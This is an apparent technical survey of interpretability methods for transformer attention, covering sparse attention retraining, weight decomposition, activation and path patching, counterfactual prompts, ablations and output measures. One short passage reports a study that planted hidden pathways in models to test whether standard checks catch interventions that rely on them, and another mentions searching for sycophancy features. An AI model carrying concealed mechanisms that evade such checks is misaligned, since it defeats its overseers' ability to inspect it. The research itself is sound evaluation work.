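Because a score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split it exactly into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. If the order and identity directions overlap, the split depends on which part one removes first. They show the split for one example, which has a visible remainder, but don't give an average.

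All of this describes the original models, but only on prompts built around a property someone thought to look for. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also searches for small sets of QK directions. According to Lee and colleagues, it looks for directions that have a causal role in a circuit.

### Retraining the model to attend less

One can make the model simpler instead of finding better tools for a complicated one. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention weight in an existing model and continue training it. Each gate is open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a set target.

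They retrained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo on sequences of 512:

| | Loss before | Target loss | Attention weights left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In GPT-2 this leaves fewer than ten connections per head in a whole sequence. On a task of copying a letter from earlier in the text, nine heads in the retrained model accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

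These circuits belong to the retrained models. A retrained model performs about as well as the original on loss and benchmarks, but the original may use different heads to reach its answers. That a model can do nearly as well with so few connections suggests that much of the original's attention is redundant, but it doesn't show which of the original's connections matter.

The model applies the gates after computing the softmax over all the sources. A source with a closed gate passes nothing on, but it still takes a share of the attention and so reduces what the open sources contribute. A diagram's open connections therefore don't show everything that affects the output.

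### Taking the weights apart

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for the parts of a computation in the weight matrices themselves. It splits each matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces $u_c v_c^T$, where $v_c$ is the direction a piece reads from and $u_c$ is the direction it writes to. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and a leftover term makes the sum equal the original matrix. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, the procedure searches for the most damaging way to remove them and trains the pieces so that even this removal does little harm.

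If $u_c v_c^T$ are the pieces of the query matrix and $\bar u_e \bar v_e^T$ those of the key matrix, then without rotation or normalisation, and apart from the leftover terms, a score in head $h$ is

$$x_i^T W_{QK}^h\, x_j = \sum_{c,e} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^h \cdot \bar u_e^h)\,(\bar v_e \cdot x_j),$$

where $u_c^h$ is the section of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. This resembles the expansion into feature pairs but needs no dictionary to rebuild the stream, so there is no error term from that source. The formula also allows one pair of pieces to act in several heads at once. One query piece, for instance, is active on some forms of verbs such as "is", and together with a particular key piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb.

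The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the method is hard to scale because it learns partly from changes in the model's final output. They instead train the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, and tie each piece to a feature of the residual stream. This let them decompose a matrix in Qwen-3-8B and several in GPT-2 small for the name task.

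The newer method's developers compared the two methods on an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B by giving a language model texts that activate one piece, along with one text that activates a different piece, and asking it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for the newer method's pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for the older method's. The gap is large, but the developers were testing their own method, and they tested one matrix in each of three models. The only attention matrix among the three was an output matrix, so the comparison doesn't cover queries and keys.

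Cao and colleagues' method also has a drawback, because its training does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights. The pieces approximate what the matrix does on typical text, whereas the older method divides up the matrix itself. Even with the older method, the claim that a few pieces suffice on a given input is an approximation, and it is only as reliable as the tests that remove the other pieces.

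### Explaining a score leaves the competition

Each of these expansions into features, directions or pieces of weight matrices explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other sources. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 when there is one other source with a score of 0, and 0.07 when there are a hundred such sources.

A comparison between two sources is easier, because the ratio of their weights depends only on their own scores:

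$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}.$$

The difference between two attention scores can be expanded term by term, and anything the two scores share cancels. This expansion can explain why a head attends more to "Mary" than to "John", but not how much attention "Mary" gets, since a third source may receive most of the attention.

Friedman and colleagues found that such competition is common in GPT-2 small. One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws the head's attention away from "://" and the feature becomes less active. This is a real counterpart to the hypothetical token D that switched off a head. To test the effect, the researchers put one to four copies of a distracting word in front of texts that fitted a rule. The more copies they added, the less active the feature became.

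In ordinary text, 5 to 25% of the examples that fit a rule also contained a distractor. A list of the texts that most activate a feature would hardly reveal this, because those texts don't contain the distractor.

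## Running a path-patching experiment

Expanding an attention score doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the head. The basic way to test this is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value on another input. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought this idea to language models from statistics, where mediation analysis separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. In a language model, the "treatment" is a change to the prompt, and the intermediate variables are components such as neurons and heads.

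### What activation patching can't separate

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
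4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

The overwritten activation affects everything downstream of it. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head may have written to the logits itself (a direct effect), changed what later heads did (an indirect effect), or both.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that path patching can distinguish two arrangements of heads, which they call mediation and amplification. In a hypothetical mediation model, head A writes nothing that the unembedding reads, but a later head B reads A's output and adds 3 to the logit difference in response. In a hypothetical amplification model, A adds 2 directly, and B reads A's output and adds 1 more. Removing A's signal by activation patching lowers the logit difference by 3 in both models. If path patching replaces A's output only on the direct route to the logits, the logit difference does not change in the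 mediation model and falls by 2 in the amplification model. B could also counteract A. If A added 5 directly and B subtracted 2 in response, activation patching would again lower the logit difference by 3, which is less than A's direct effect.

### From a sender to a receiver

The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues introduced tests one connection at a time. It needs a reference input, whose prediction is to be explained, and a counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement. The sender is the head whose output the experimenter replaces. The receiver is the one place that gets to see the replacement, either the query, key or value of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure is:

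1. Run the model on both inputs and save the output of every head.
2. Run the reference input again. Replace the sender's output with the one from the counterfactual run, and freeze all the other heads, which means forcing them to output what they did in the first reference run. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute.
3. During this run, save the query, key or value that the receiver computes from the altered stream. The receiver's own output stays frozen.
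4. Run the reference input once more with nothing frozen and the sender back to normal. Insert the saved query, key or value into the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Measure the logit difference and compare it with the original one. Average the change over many pairs of inputs. (Wang and colleagues used more than 200.)

Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Returning the sender to normal in step 4 removes its influence on the rest of the model. The experiment therefore measures the sender's effect on the output through one input of the receiver. This effect includes every route from the receiver to the logits, whether direct or through later heads. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the logits from step 2 are the result and no further run is needed.

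With the other heads frozen, nothing can carry the change from one token position to another, so the sender has to write at the position where the receiver reads. That is the destination for a query and the source for a key or value. To find out what makes head 9.9 attend to "Mary" from the final "to", one would patch the outputs of earlier heads at "to" and let them reach only the head's query. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, which they do in Wang and colleagues' sentences because the names, places and objects are all single tokens.

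Researchers usually search backwards, first testing every head against the logits, then testing earlier heads against the inputs of the heads that mattered, and so on. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses path patching to identify four groups of heads in sequence. In GPT-2 small, testing all 144 heads against the logits takes 146 runs for each pair of prompts. Testing the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 against a query in layer 9 takes 218 runs per pair, or 43,600 runs for 200 pairs. *APP* (2025), which looks for ways to speed this up, still describes circuit discovery as computationally expensive.

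Several receivers can be patched together, but if they are in different layers, the patch omits the effect of earlier receivers on later ones. Suppose the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0. The query saved for 10.0 comes from a run in which 9.9 was frozen, so it doesn't reflect any change in what 9.9 writes. Wang and colleagues knew that the heads that write names to the output influence one another, so they used ordinary activation patching, which allows those interactions, to measure how a group of earlier heads affects these heads.

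### Do MLPs count as part of the connection?

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes the bookkeeping easier to follow. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their method with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$a = f_0(x) + x, \qquad y = f_1(a) + a.$$

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. On the reference input, $f_0$ outputs 2, so $a$ is 3, $f_1$ outputs 9 and the final output is 12. On the counterfactual input, all of these values are 0.

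Suppose the sender is $f_0$ and the receiver is the input of $f_1$. Replacing the sender's output of 2 with 0 makes the receiver 0 + 1 = 1, and we save this value. In the final run, $f_0$ outputs 2 again but $f_1$ receives the saved 1, so the model's output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Now let the receiver be the final output, $f_0$ a head, and $f_1$ an MLP. With $f_1$ frozen at 9, replacing the head's output gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, a direct effect of −2. If $f_1$ recomputes, the output is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the direct effect is −10.

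Wang and colleagues' procedure recomputes the MLPs, so a route counts as direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has three MLPs between it and the logits, and a change can pass through or skip each one, which gives eight direct routes. A head in layer 0 has 12 MLPs after it, which gives 4,096. Freezing the MLPs would leave only the route along the skip connections, so the receiver's input would change only by the change in the sender's output, rescaled by layer normalisation. The measurement would then miss any effect that depends on an MLP processing the sender's output.

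Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, needed to treat MLPs as separate components. They studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32, and used a counterfactual in which the first year is 1701. In their notation, patching the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits leaves out the route through MLP 11. To find which components act through MLP 10, they therefore replaced a component's signal on two paths at once, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and one from MLP 10 through MLP 11. In this task, the last four MLPs contribute more to the output than most heads do directly. If the researchers had let the MLPs recompute, much of that contribution would have appeared as a direct effect of the heads that feed them.

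Both conventions are legitimate, but their numbers aren't comparable, and a paper's description doesn't always make clear which one it uses. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe four runs in which every downstream component except the receivers keeps its old activation. They later add that their GPT-2 Medium experiments recompute the MLPs, as Wang and colleagues do, so implementing the four runs as listed would measure something different.

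### A separate input for every path

Many complete paths from input to output can share the connection between a sender and a receiver. If we treat each head as a single node and leave out the MLPs, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ paths in GPT-2 small contain the connection from a given head in layer 8 to a given head in layer 9. Patching that connection affects all of them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) argues that this makes tracing information less precise, and proposes a method for replacing one complete path at a time.

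Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version works with any set of paths. One writes the whole network as a formula in $x$ alone, then gives each occurrence of $x$ its own label:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 = (2x_3 + x_2)^2 + 2x_1 + x_0.$$

There is one labelled input for each path. In terms of the network's graph, whenever a component's output goes to two places, one copies the component along with everything upstream of it, and continues until no two paths share anything. Each path can then get the reference input or the counterfactual input without affecting the others. In the example:

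| Paths that get the counterfactual input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 |
| $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | 4 | −8 |
| $x \to f_1$ | 7 | −5 |
| both paths through $f_1$ | 3 | −9 |
| $x \to f_0 \to$ output | 10 | −2 |
| $x \to$ output | 11 | −1 |
| both paths through $f_0$ | 2 | −10 |
| all four | 0 | −12 |

Patching $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ gives 4, the same result as the sender-receiver procedure. The table also includes activation patching, because overwriting a component's output is equivalent to changing every path through it. Activation patching $f_0$ gives 2.

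The number of copies grows exponentially with depth, so real software doesn't build them all. Copies that receive the same inputs have the same value, which a program can compute once and store.

This works best if all the patched paths use the same counterfactual input, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend that as the default. Suppose $f_0(x) = -x$, so the layer cancels the skip connection and $f_0(x) + x$ is always 0. Changing the input of one path from 1 to 0 moves the sum to 1 or −1, so each path looks important by itself. Changing both leaves the sum at 0, which is correct because the two paths together have no effect. With separate counterfactual inputs of 2 for the skip connection and 5 for $f_0$, the sum would be −3, a value the network can't produce on any input.

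The graph can be as fine as the question requires. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues split attention layers into heads and sequences into single positions. They also split an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and the remainder. One could use this last split to test whether the paths into a head's query matter only through a few feature directions.

### Pearl's path-specific effects

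The idea of switching inputs path by path comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented in 2001. A direct effect is comparatively easy to measure, because one can hold all the intermediate variables constant and see what change remains. An indirect effect can't be isolated this way, since holding variables constant never blocks a direct link.

In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. To measure the drug's indirect effect through aspirin, an experimenter would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The general definition extends this to any set of paths. Each variable receives new values from its inputs along the chosen paths, while its other inputs keep their values from the reference condition. The path-specific effect is the resulting change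 in the outcome.

For $x \to f_0 \to f_1$, this effect is −8. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their method matches Pearl's definition. However, they treat the patched output, which is 4 here, as the path-specific effect, while Pearl subtracts the reference outcome from it.

The definition is hard to apply in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions under which one can still estimate such effects, and he found that for some path-specific effects even fairly strong assumptions aren't enough. But one can run a neural network on both inputs, save every intermediate value and combine these values in any way, so one can calculate the effect directly for a given pair of prompts and a given graph.

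### Why the effects don't add up

The four single-path effects in the example are −8, −5, −2 and −1. They sum to −16, yet switching all four paths changes the output by only −12. The reason is the square in $f_1$, which expands to

$$(2x_3 + x_2)^2 = 4x_3^2 + 4x_3x_2 + x_2^2.$$

On the reference input, the terms are 4, 4 and 1. The middle term depends on both paths, so patching either one removes it. Adding up the single-path effects therefore counts its removal twice.

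These experiments all start from the reference run and corrupt part of it. One can also start from the counterfactual run and restore part of it, by giving the reference input to some of the paths. (Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising.) Restoring $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ by itself raises the output from 0 to 4, although corrupting the same path lowered it by 8:

| Path | Corrupting it | Restoring it |
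|---|---|---|
| $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | −8 | +4 |
| $x \to f_1$ | −5 | +1 |
| $x \to f_0 \to$ output | −2 | +2 |
| $x \to$ output | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | −16 | +8 |
| All four paths together | −12 | +12 |

The restored amounts sum to 8, not 12, because no single restoration brings back the middle term. The path through both layers therefore accounts for two thirds of the output when we corrupt it and one third when we restore it. Both figures are correct, because corrupting the path measures how much output is lost while the other paths still work, and restoring it measures how much output it produces while the others are corrupted.

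Pearl proved that the total effect equals the effect of corrupting some of the paths minus the effect of restoring all the others. Here, restoring the other three paths gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the total effect is −8 − 4 = −12. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the same split as a "pure" effect along the chosen paths, measured while the rest still have their reference input, plus a "total" effect along the rest, measured after the chosen ones have changed. In a linear network, the order in which the paths are changed makes no difference, and the single-path effects add up to the total effect.

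Heimersheim and Nanda explain the practical consequences with logic gates. Suppose that two components feed a third:

| The third component needs | Corrupting one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| both inputs (AND) | breaks the behaviour | does nothing |
| either input (OR) | does nothing | restores the behaviour |

Corrupting finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, while restoring does the opposite. In Pearl's extreme example of an AND gate, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Starting from no treatment, neither the drug nor the aspirin does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a transformer head that depends on an earlier one can behave like an AND gate, and redundant heads can behave like an OR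 gate.

They also warn that restoring a late component can hide the role of earlier ones. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the prediction, but doesn't reveal that the head matters, because the saved value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted.

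Path patching can find the missing parts of this circuit, but the connections it identifies again depend on the direction of patching. Restoring two connections is enough, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head's corrected output then reaches the neuron normally. When corrupting everything outside the circuit, one must also keep the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this second approach to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

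### Checking the code

Path patching is easy to get slightly wrong, and a wrong program will still produce a plausible heatmap. Some results are known in advance, however:

- If the counterfactual input is the same as the reference input, every effect must be zero apart from rounding. In the small network the output stays at 12.
- If every path gets the counterfactual input, the output must be the counterfactual one, which is 0 in the small network.
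- If the sender comes after the receiver, the effect must be zero. The same goes for a sender in the receiver's own layer, or one that writes at another position.

In GPT-2, a convenient way to run the second check is to replace the outputs of all 144 heads at the last position with their values from the counterfactual run, and let the MLPs and normalisations recompute. If both prompts end with the same token at the same position, the logits there must match those of the counterfactual run, since nothing else at that position differs. They generally won't match if the program has frozen the MLPs by mistake.

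The third check detects whether the program has left the sender's replacement in place during the final run. This error turns the experiment into activation patching with an extra change at the receiver, and a sender in a late layer will appear to affect a receiver in an early one.

The weights provide one more test. When the receiver is the final residual stream and both the MLPs and the last normalisation stay frozen, the change in the logit difference has to equal

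$$\frac{(\hat u_{\text{Mary}} - \hat u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Delta o}{\sigma},$$

where $\Delta o$ is the change in the sender's output, $\sigma$ comes from the reference run, and $\hat u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $\hat u_{\text{John}}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two names, with the normalisation's fixed parts folded in.

Models whose heads share keys and values need extra care, because patching a shared key or value can affect several heads at once. Wessel replaces each query head's result vector just before it reaches $W_O$, which changes that head's output without changing the shared matrices. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, changes where a head attends by patching its attention scores on certain tokens instead of the keys, which three other heads also use.

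A path-patching experiment needs controls even when the code is correct, because replacing almost any few heads will change the output somewhat. Wessel, who restores behaviour rather than corrupting it, uses two controls. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the specific tokens.

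*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows how a control can change the conclusion. It studies why language models change their answer when the prompt suggests one. Patching three early heads that attend to the suggestion undid 17 of 76 such changes, while patching three random heads from the same range of layers undid 10. With a set of later heads frozen, the random heads undid only 3, so those later heads also pass on the effects of heads that have no special connection to the suggestion. Without the control, the results could have been taken as evidence of a dedicated route from the three early heads to the later ones.

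Picking the strongest of many heads also exaggerates their effects, because some will rank highly partly by luck. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* deals with this by splitting its input pairs into three sets. It uses the first to test all 1,152 heads one at a time, and the second to patch the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together. It then tests the chosen heads once on the third set, which was not used to select them.

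## Choosing the counterfactual prompt and the measure

If a component's output is the same on the reference and counterfactual prompts, patching it has no effect, even if the prediction depends heavily on that component. Patching can therefore only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can show where the model handles the politician's identity, but not what makes the model expect a country, because a country completes both prompts.

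### Several contrasts for one sentence

Take the reference prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Changing only the names gives several counterfactual prompts:

| Names, in order | Answer | What differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | John, the second name | the answer and its position |
| John, Mary … John | Mary, the second name | the answer's position only |
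| John, Mary … Mary | John, the first name | the answer but not its position |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | Alice, the first name | the names but not their arrangement |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | none | the names, and whether one occurs twice |

Making Mary the subject isolates the choice between two names that both prompts contain. A head that signals only that some name has occurred twice has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. If the counterfactual prompt instead uses three unrelated names, no name occurs twice, and patching the same head can have a large effect. This contrast reveals more of the mechanism, but we can no longer tell from a large effect whether the head carried a name, a position or the fact of repetition. Neither counterfactual prompt reveals the heads that make the model expect a name in the first place.

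Heimersheim and Nanda list similar variants. One row of their table describes a variant that keeps the same subject, but the example changes the subject, so it's worth writing out the answer and its position for every prompt.

The choice of contrast can completely change which heads seem important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Wang and colleagues had already found three name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Measured by logit difference, the two contrasts detected:

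| Names in the corrupted prompt | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Alice, Bob … John | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Zhang and Nanda attribute this to different contrasts tracing different information. A restored S-inhibition head probably can't help in the second case because the prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers have no "Mary" to attend to. A restored name mover, by contrast, writes "Mary" itself.

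Wessel uses two contrasts in a task where three-token patterns follow either the rule ABA or ABB. Changing the rule but keeping the answer token picks out heads that work out the rule, while changing the answer but keeping the rule picks out heads that retrieve the answer. Neither contrast reveals heads that contribute equally to both rules. Patching the identified heads with activations from ten-example prompts raised accuracy on one-example prompts to 88%, compared with the 99% the model reaches with ten real examples. Wessel thinks the gap is probably due to the heads that both contrasts miss.

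Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit. To confirm a circuit, the prompts should vary everything it supposedly handles, but the two prompts still need the same format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma 2-2B for features related to sycophancy, keeping a fixed set of multiple-choice questions as target prompts and varying only the contrasting ones. The search failed completely when the contrasting texts came from Wikipedia or the general web.

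Some results are less sensitive to this choice. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four counterfactual strategies for studying how protein models detect repeated sequences. The choice of strategy affected the size of the circuits more than their shared core. All four strategies targeted the same behaviour, however, whereas the contrasts in the name task change different properties. To keep scores comparable, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes one counterfactual for every input in its benchmark.

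### What each kind of ablation removes

Ablation raises the same problem, because the replacement value determines what information disappears. Suppose a hypothetical head writes two numbers. The first is always 4, and later components rely on it as a constant. The second adds directly to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and is 3 when the answer is "Mary" and −3 when it is "John". On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the usual replacements do the following:

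| Replacement | Output | What it removes | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | everything, including the constant | often large |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | (4, 0) | whatever varies between prompts | usually smaller, though no prompt may produce the mean |
| Resampling from a "John" prompt | (4, −3) | whatever differs between the two prompts, replacing it with the other prompt's information | the output is normal, but may not fit the rest of the run |
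| Gaussian noise on token embeddings | depends on the noise | some or all of the information about those tokens | often large, since the embeddings match no real token |

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later components relied on the average activation, so they replaced activations with their means over sentences with three unrelated names. Means over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which helps the model answer. They also computed separate means for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

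Resampling adds information as well as removing it. In the example, mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 3, while resampling lowers it by 6 because it also adds evidence for the wrong name. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a toy model that a patch's effect depends on the difference between the two inputs, while zero ablation's effect depends only on the component's value on the input under study. The two methods can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters. If two components each add 0.5 in favour of "Mary", deleting one leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.5, but replacing one with a value of −1 from another prompt puts "John" ahead by 0.5.

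*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss. Its experiments use zero ablation, and it repeats the main ones with mean ablation to check whether the findings hold. This is sensible because any score depends on the replacement as well as on the components. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit together with its patching setting.

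Gaussian noise needs no matching prompt, but it can disrupt more than the information it is meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing the repeated name with the other name. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the name kept this pattern but switched the names' roles, while noise left 0.26 of the attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

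The split attention doesn't prove that noise disrupted the model, since a model working normally might also divide its attention if it couldn't tell which name occurred twice. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives better evidence. It recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

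Noise also gave odd results in the task of completing a year with a later one. Replacing the year's last two digits with "01" identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all found in earlier studies. Noise, with the same logit measure, identified only two of them. No simple correction will fix such differences, because their direction varies between tasks and models. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the MLPs two to five times higher than token replacement did, but in GPT-J's addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

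### Completing a number range

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two approaches on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N ranges from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small often continues with a somewhat larger number, and it assigns numerical completions an average probability of 88.1%. The researchers replaced a head's output with its value from a run with either a noise-corrupted input or a different N.

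| Heads replaced | Chance of a number, noise | Chance of a number, different number | Shift among numbers, noise | Shift among numbers, different number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| all 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 0.883 | 3.393 |

(The last two columns give the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, considering only numerical completions. It is 0 if the two agree.)

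Changing 20 to 70 still leaves a number in the prompt. If head 5.6 carries only the information that a number is present, its output is the same for both prompts and patching has no effect. Noise can make the number's embedding stop resembling a number, which removes the signal and makes a numerical completion less likely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation that the results support. Noise could also have lowered the probability by giving later layers an activation they never normally receive. A counterfactual prompt with an ordinary word before the hyphen would help distinguish these explanations.

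The 88.1% in the last row was guaranteed, because replacing all the heads' outputs reproduces the run on the other number, and such runs also average 88.1%. Using a different number shifts the choice among numbers much more than using noise does, probably because a different number supplies definite but wrong information.

### Normal prompts can still produce abnormal mixtures

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens with similar ones because this keeps the corrupted prompt close to normal text. Heimersheim and Nanda preferred counterfactual prompts to other ablations, partly for this reason. But a patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may not resemble any normal run.

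*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can produce activations outside a model's normal range. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre. Path patching makes similar mixtures, because the receiver's input combines one head's counterfactual output with the reference outputs of all the other components.

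In real models, Grant and colleagues found abnormal activations with three other kinds of intervention, including patches along the difference between two averages. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The abnormality is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Measuring the distance from normal activations doesn't settle whether a successful intervention relied on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on the benchmark prompts, but interventions could activate them. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.62 at identifying successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

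In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is encouraging for experiments on GPT-2, although the check can miss unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one method that searches for directions to patch depended on neurons outside their normal range.

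### When the measures disagree

An experimenter also has to choose how to measure the change in the output. The main options are the logit difference, the right answer's probability, the loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token) and the KL divergence between the original predictions $P$ and the patched ones $P'$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P') = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}.$$

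Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". In the invented example below, one patch lowers both names' logits by 2, and another raises both to 4:

| | Logits: Mary, John, the | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | Loss if Mary is next | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 47% | 0.76 | 0 |
| Both names lowered by 2 | 0, −2, 2 | 2 | 12% | 2.14 | 0.45 |
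| Both names raised to 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 47% | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Lowering both names' logits makes "Mary" much less likely but leaves the model's preference between the names intact. Raising both logits to 4 makes the two names equally likely without changing the probability of "Mary". The loss depends only on that probability, so it changes under the first patch but not the second. KL divergence is nonzero for both patches, but you can't tell from its value alone what changed.

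The logit difference is a good measure for a two-way choice because it fits the way heads add their outputs to the residual stream. A change in probability depends much more on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty.

Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task, 10.7 and 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, the original answer's probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detected. The logit difference revealed both heads in both experiments.

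When activations are restored, the logit difference can make damage look like recovery. For example, the difference might be 3 on the reference prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so that all its logits are equal would give a difference of 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this. The percentage is also undefined when both prompts have the same logit difference, which can happen if only the answer's position changes. In that case, the raw change is the measure to report.

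Some tasks have more than two candidate answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternatives from the logit of the model's original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer with the average of all four options, so that components that lower wrong answers also count. But an average can hide a change in the strongest alternative, because raising the logit of one of nine alternatives by 9 raises their average by only 1.

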